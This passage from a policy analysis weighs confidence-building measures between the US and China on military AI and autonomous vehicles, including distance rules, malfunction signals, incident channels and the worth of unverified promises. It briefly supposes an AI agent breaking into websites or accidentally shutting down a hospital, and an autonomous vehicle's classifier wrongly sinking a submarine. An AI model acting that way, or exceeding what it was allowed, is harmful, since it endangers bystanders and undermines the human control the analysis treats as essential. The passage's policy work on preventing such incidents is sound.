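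| Incident channel | Whether anyone answers, and how fast | The answer may be false |
| Published doctrine | The text, and behaviour over time | Secret orders may differ |
| Shared accident reports | Details that its own sensors also recorded | Reports reveal technical faults |

Distance rules are the most useful for nuclear stability, but mainly around fixed sites. China could ask American vehicles to stay 50 kilometres from a submarine base without revealing anything new, but asking the same for a submarine on patrol would tell Washington where the submarine was. Even the rule around the base would run into territorial disputes, because an American commander would not want to treat contested waters as Chinese.

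Signals could help states tell whether a rival's vehicle crossed the boundary by mistake or on orders. CNAS proposes a signal for vehicles whose operators have lost control of them. Ships already show something similar, two red lights one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre normally. A government could abuse the proposed signal by showing it on a vehicle it had deliberately sent into forbidden waters. The signal would also reveal to an enemy that its jamming had worked, so navies would be more willing to use it in peacetime than in war.

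A published doctrine could include what Founders Pledge calls a "shoot second" posture, in which armed autonomous vehicles return fire but never fire first. Nobody could confirm the programming, but rivals would notice over hundreds of encounters whether the vehicles held their fire. However, peacetime behaviour is weak evidence about orders that take effect in a war.

Accident reports are the only measure in the table that could have revealed a case like the cargo ship to the other side. Militaries will also like this measure least, since a rival could learn from an honest report how to fool the same software again.

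### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Interest revived in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

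China and the United States held the first session of a new AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

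A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the new incident channel or what would follow an alert. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November. As of early December, it was unclear whether the session had taken place or whether the channel was working.

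The channel seems meant mainly for civilian AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first need its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

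A drone that strays towards a submarine base might not meet any of these descriptions, and economic officials run the dialogue. Navies would more naturally use a military communication line. CNAS wrote in 2024 that China seemed to treat such lines as a reward for better American behaviour, although they are most useful when relations are bad. Military talks have since resumed, but China could suspend them again.

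### What an unverified promise is worth

In their May 2026 article for CNAS, Stokes and Remler argue that talks can help each side distinguish accidents from the intended use of AI weapons. A promise also gives officials in each government something to cite when a colleague proposes automating one more step.

An agreement can limit violence even when it is broken. India and China had agreed years earlier to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs rather than guns. Soldiers died, but CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths. It also reports that cooperation broke down afterwards, as each violation made the remaining rules less credible.

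Sceptics point to China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, and fear that a new promise would restrain only the United States. Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

The assurance-game argument for trusting an unverified promise holds for promises about nuclear use, where a leader gains little by cheating. Tracking an opponent's missile submarines brings a real advantage in war, so a promise not to track them deserves much less trust. A government that relied on that promise, for example by keeping fewer submarines at sea, could be worse off than if it had no promise.

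A promise that humans will always be involved can also make an accident look worse. Suppose the classifier on an American unmanned vehicle fails and the vehicle sinks a Chinese submarine. If Beijing believes the promise, it may conclude that a person ordered the attack. If Washington says the software acted alone, it admits to breaking the promise, so officials may hesitate to say so during the hours when the explanation would help most. A promise that also required each side to report malfunctions quickly would make it easier to tell the truth.
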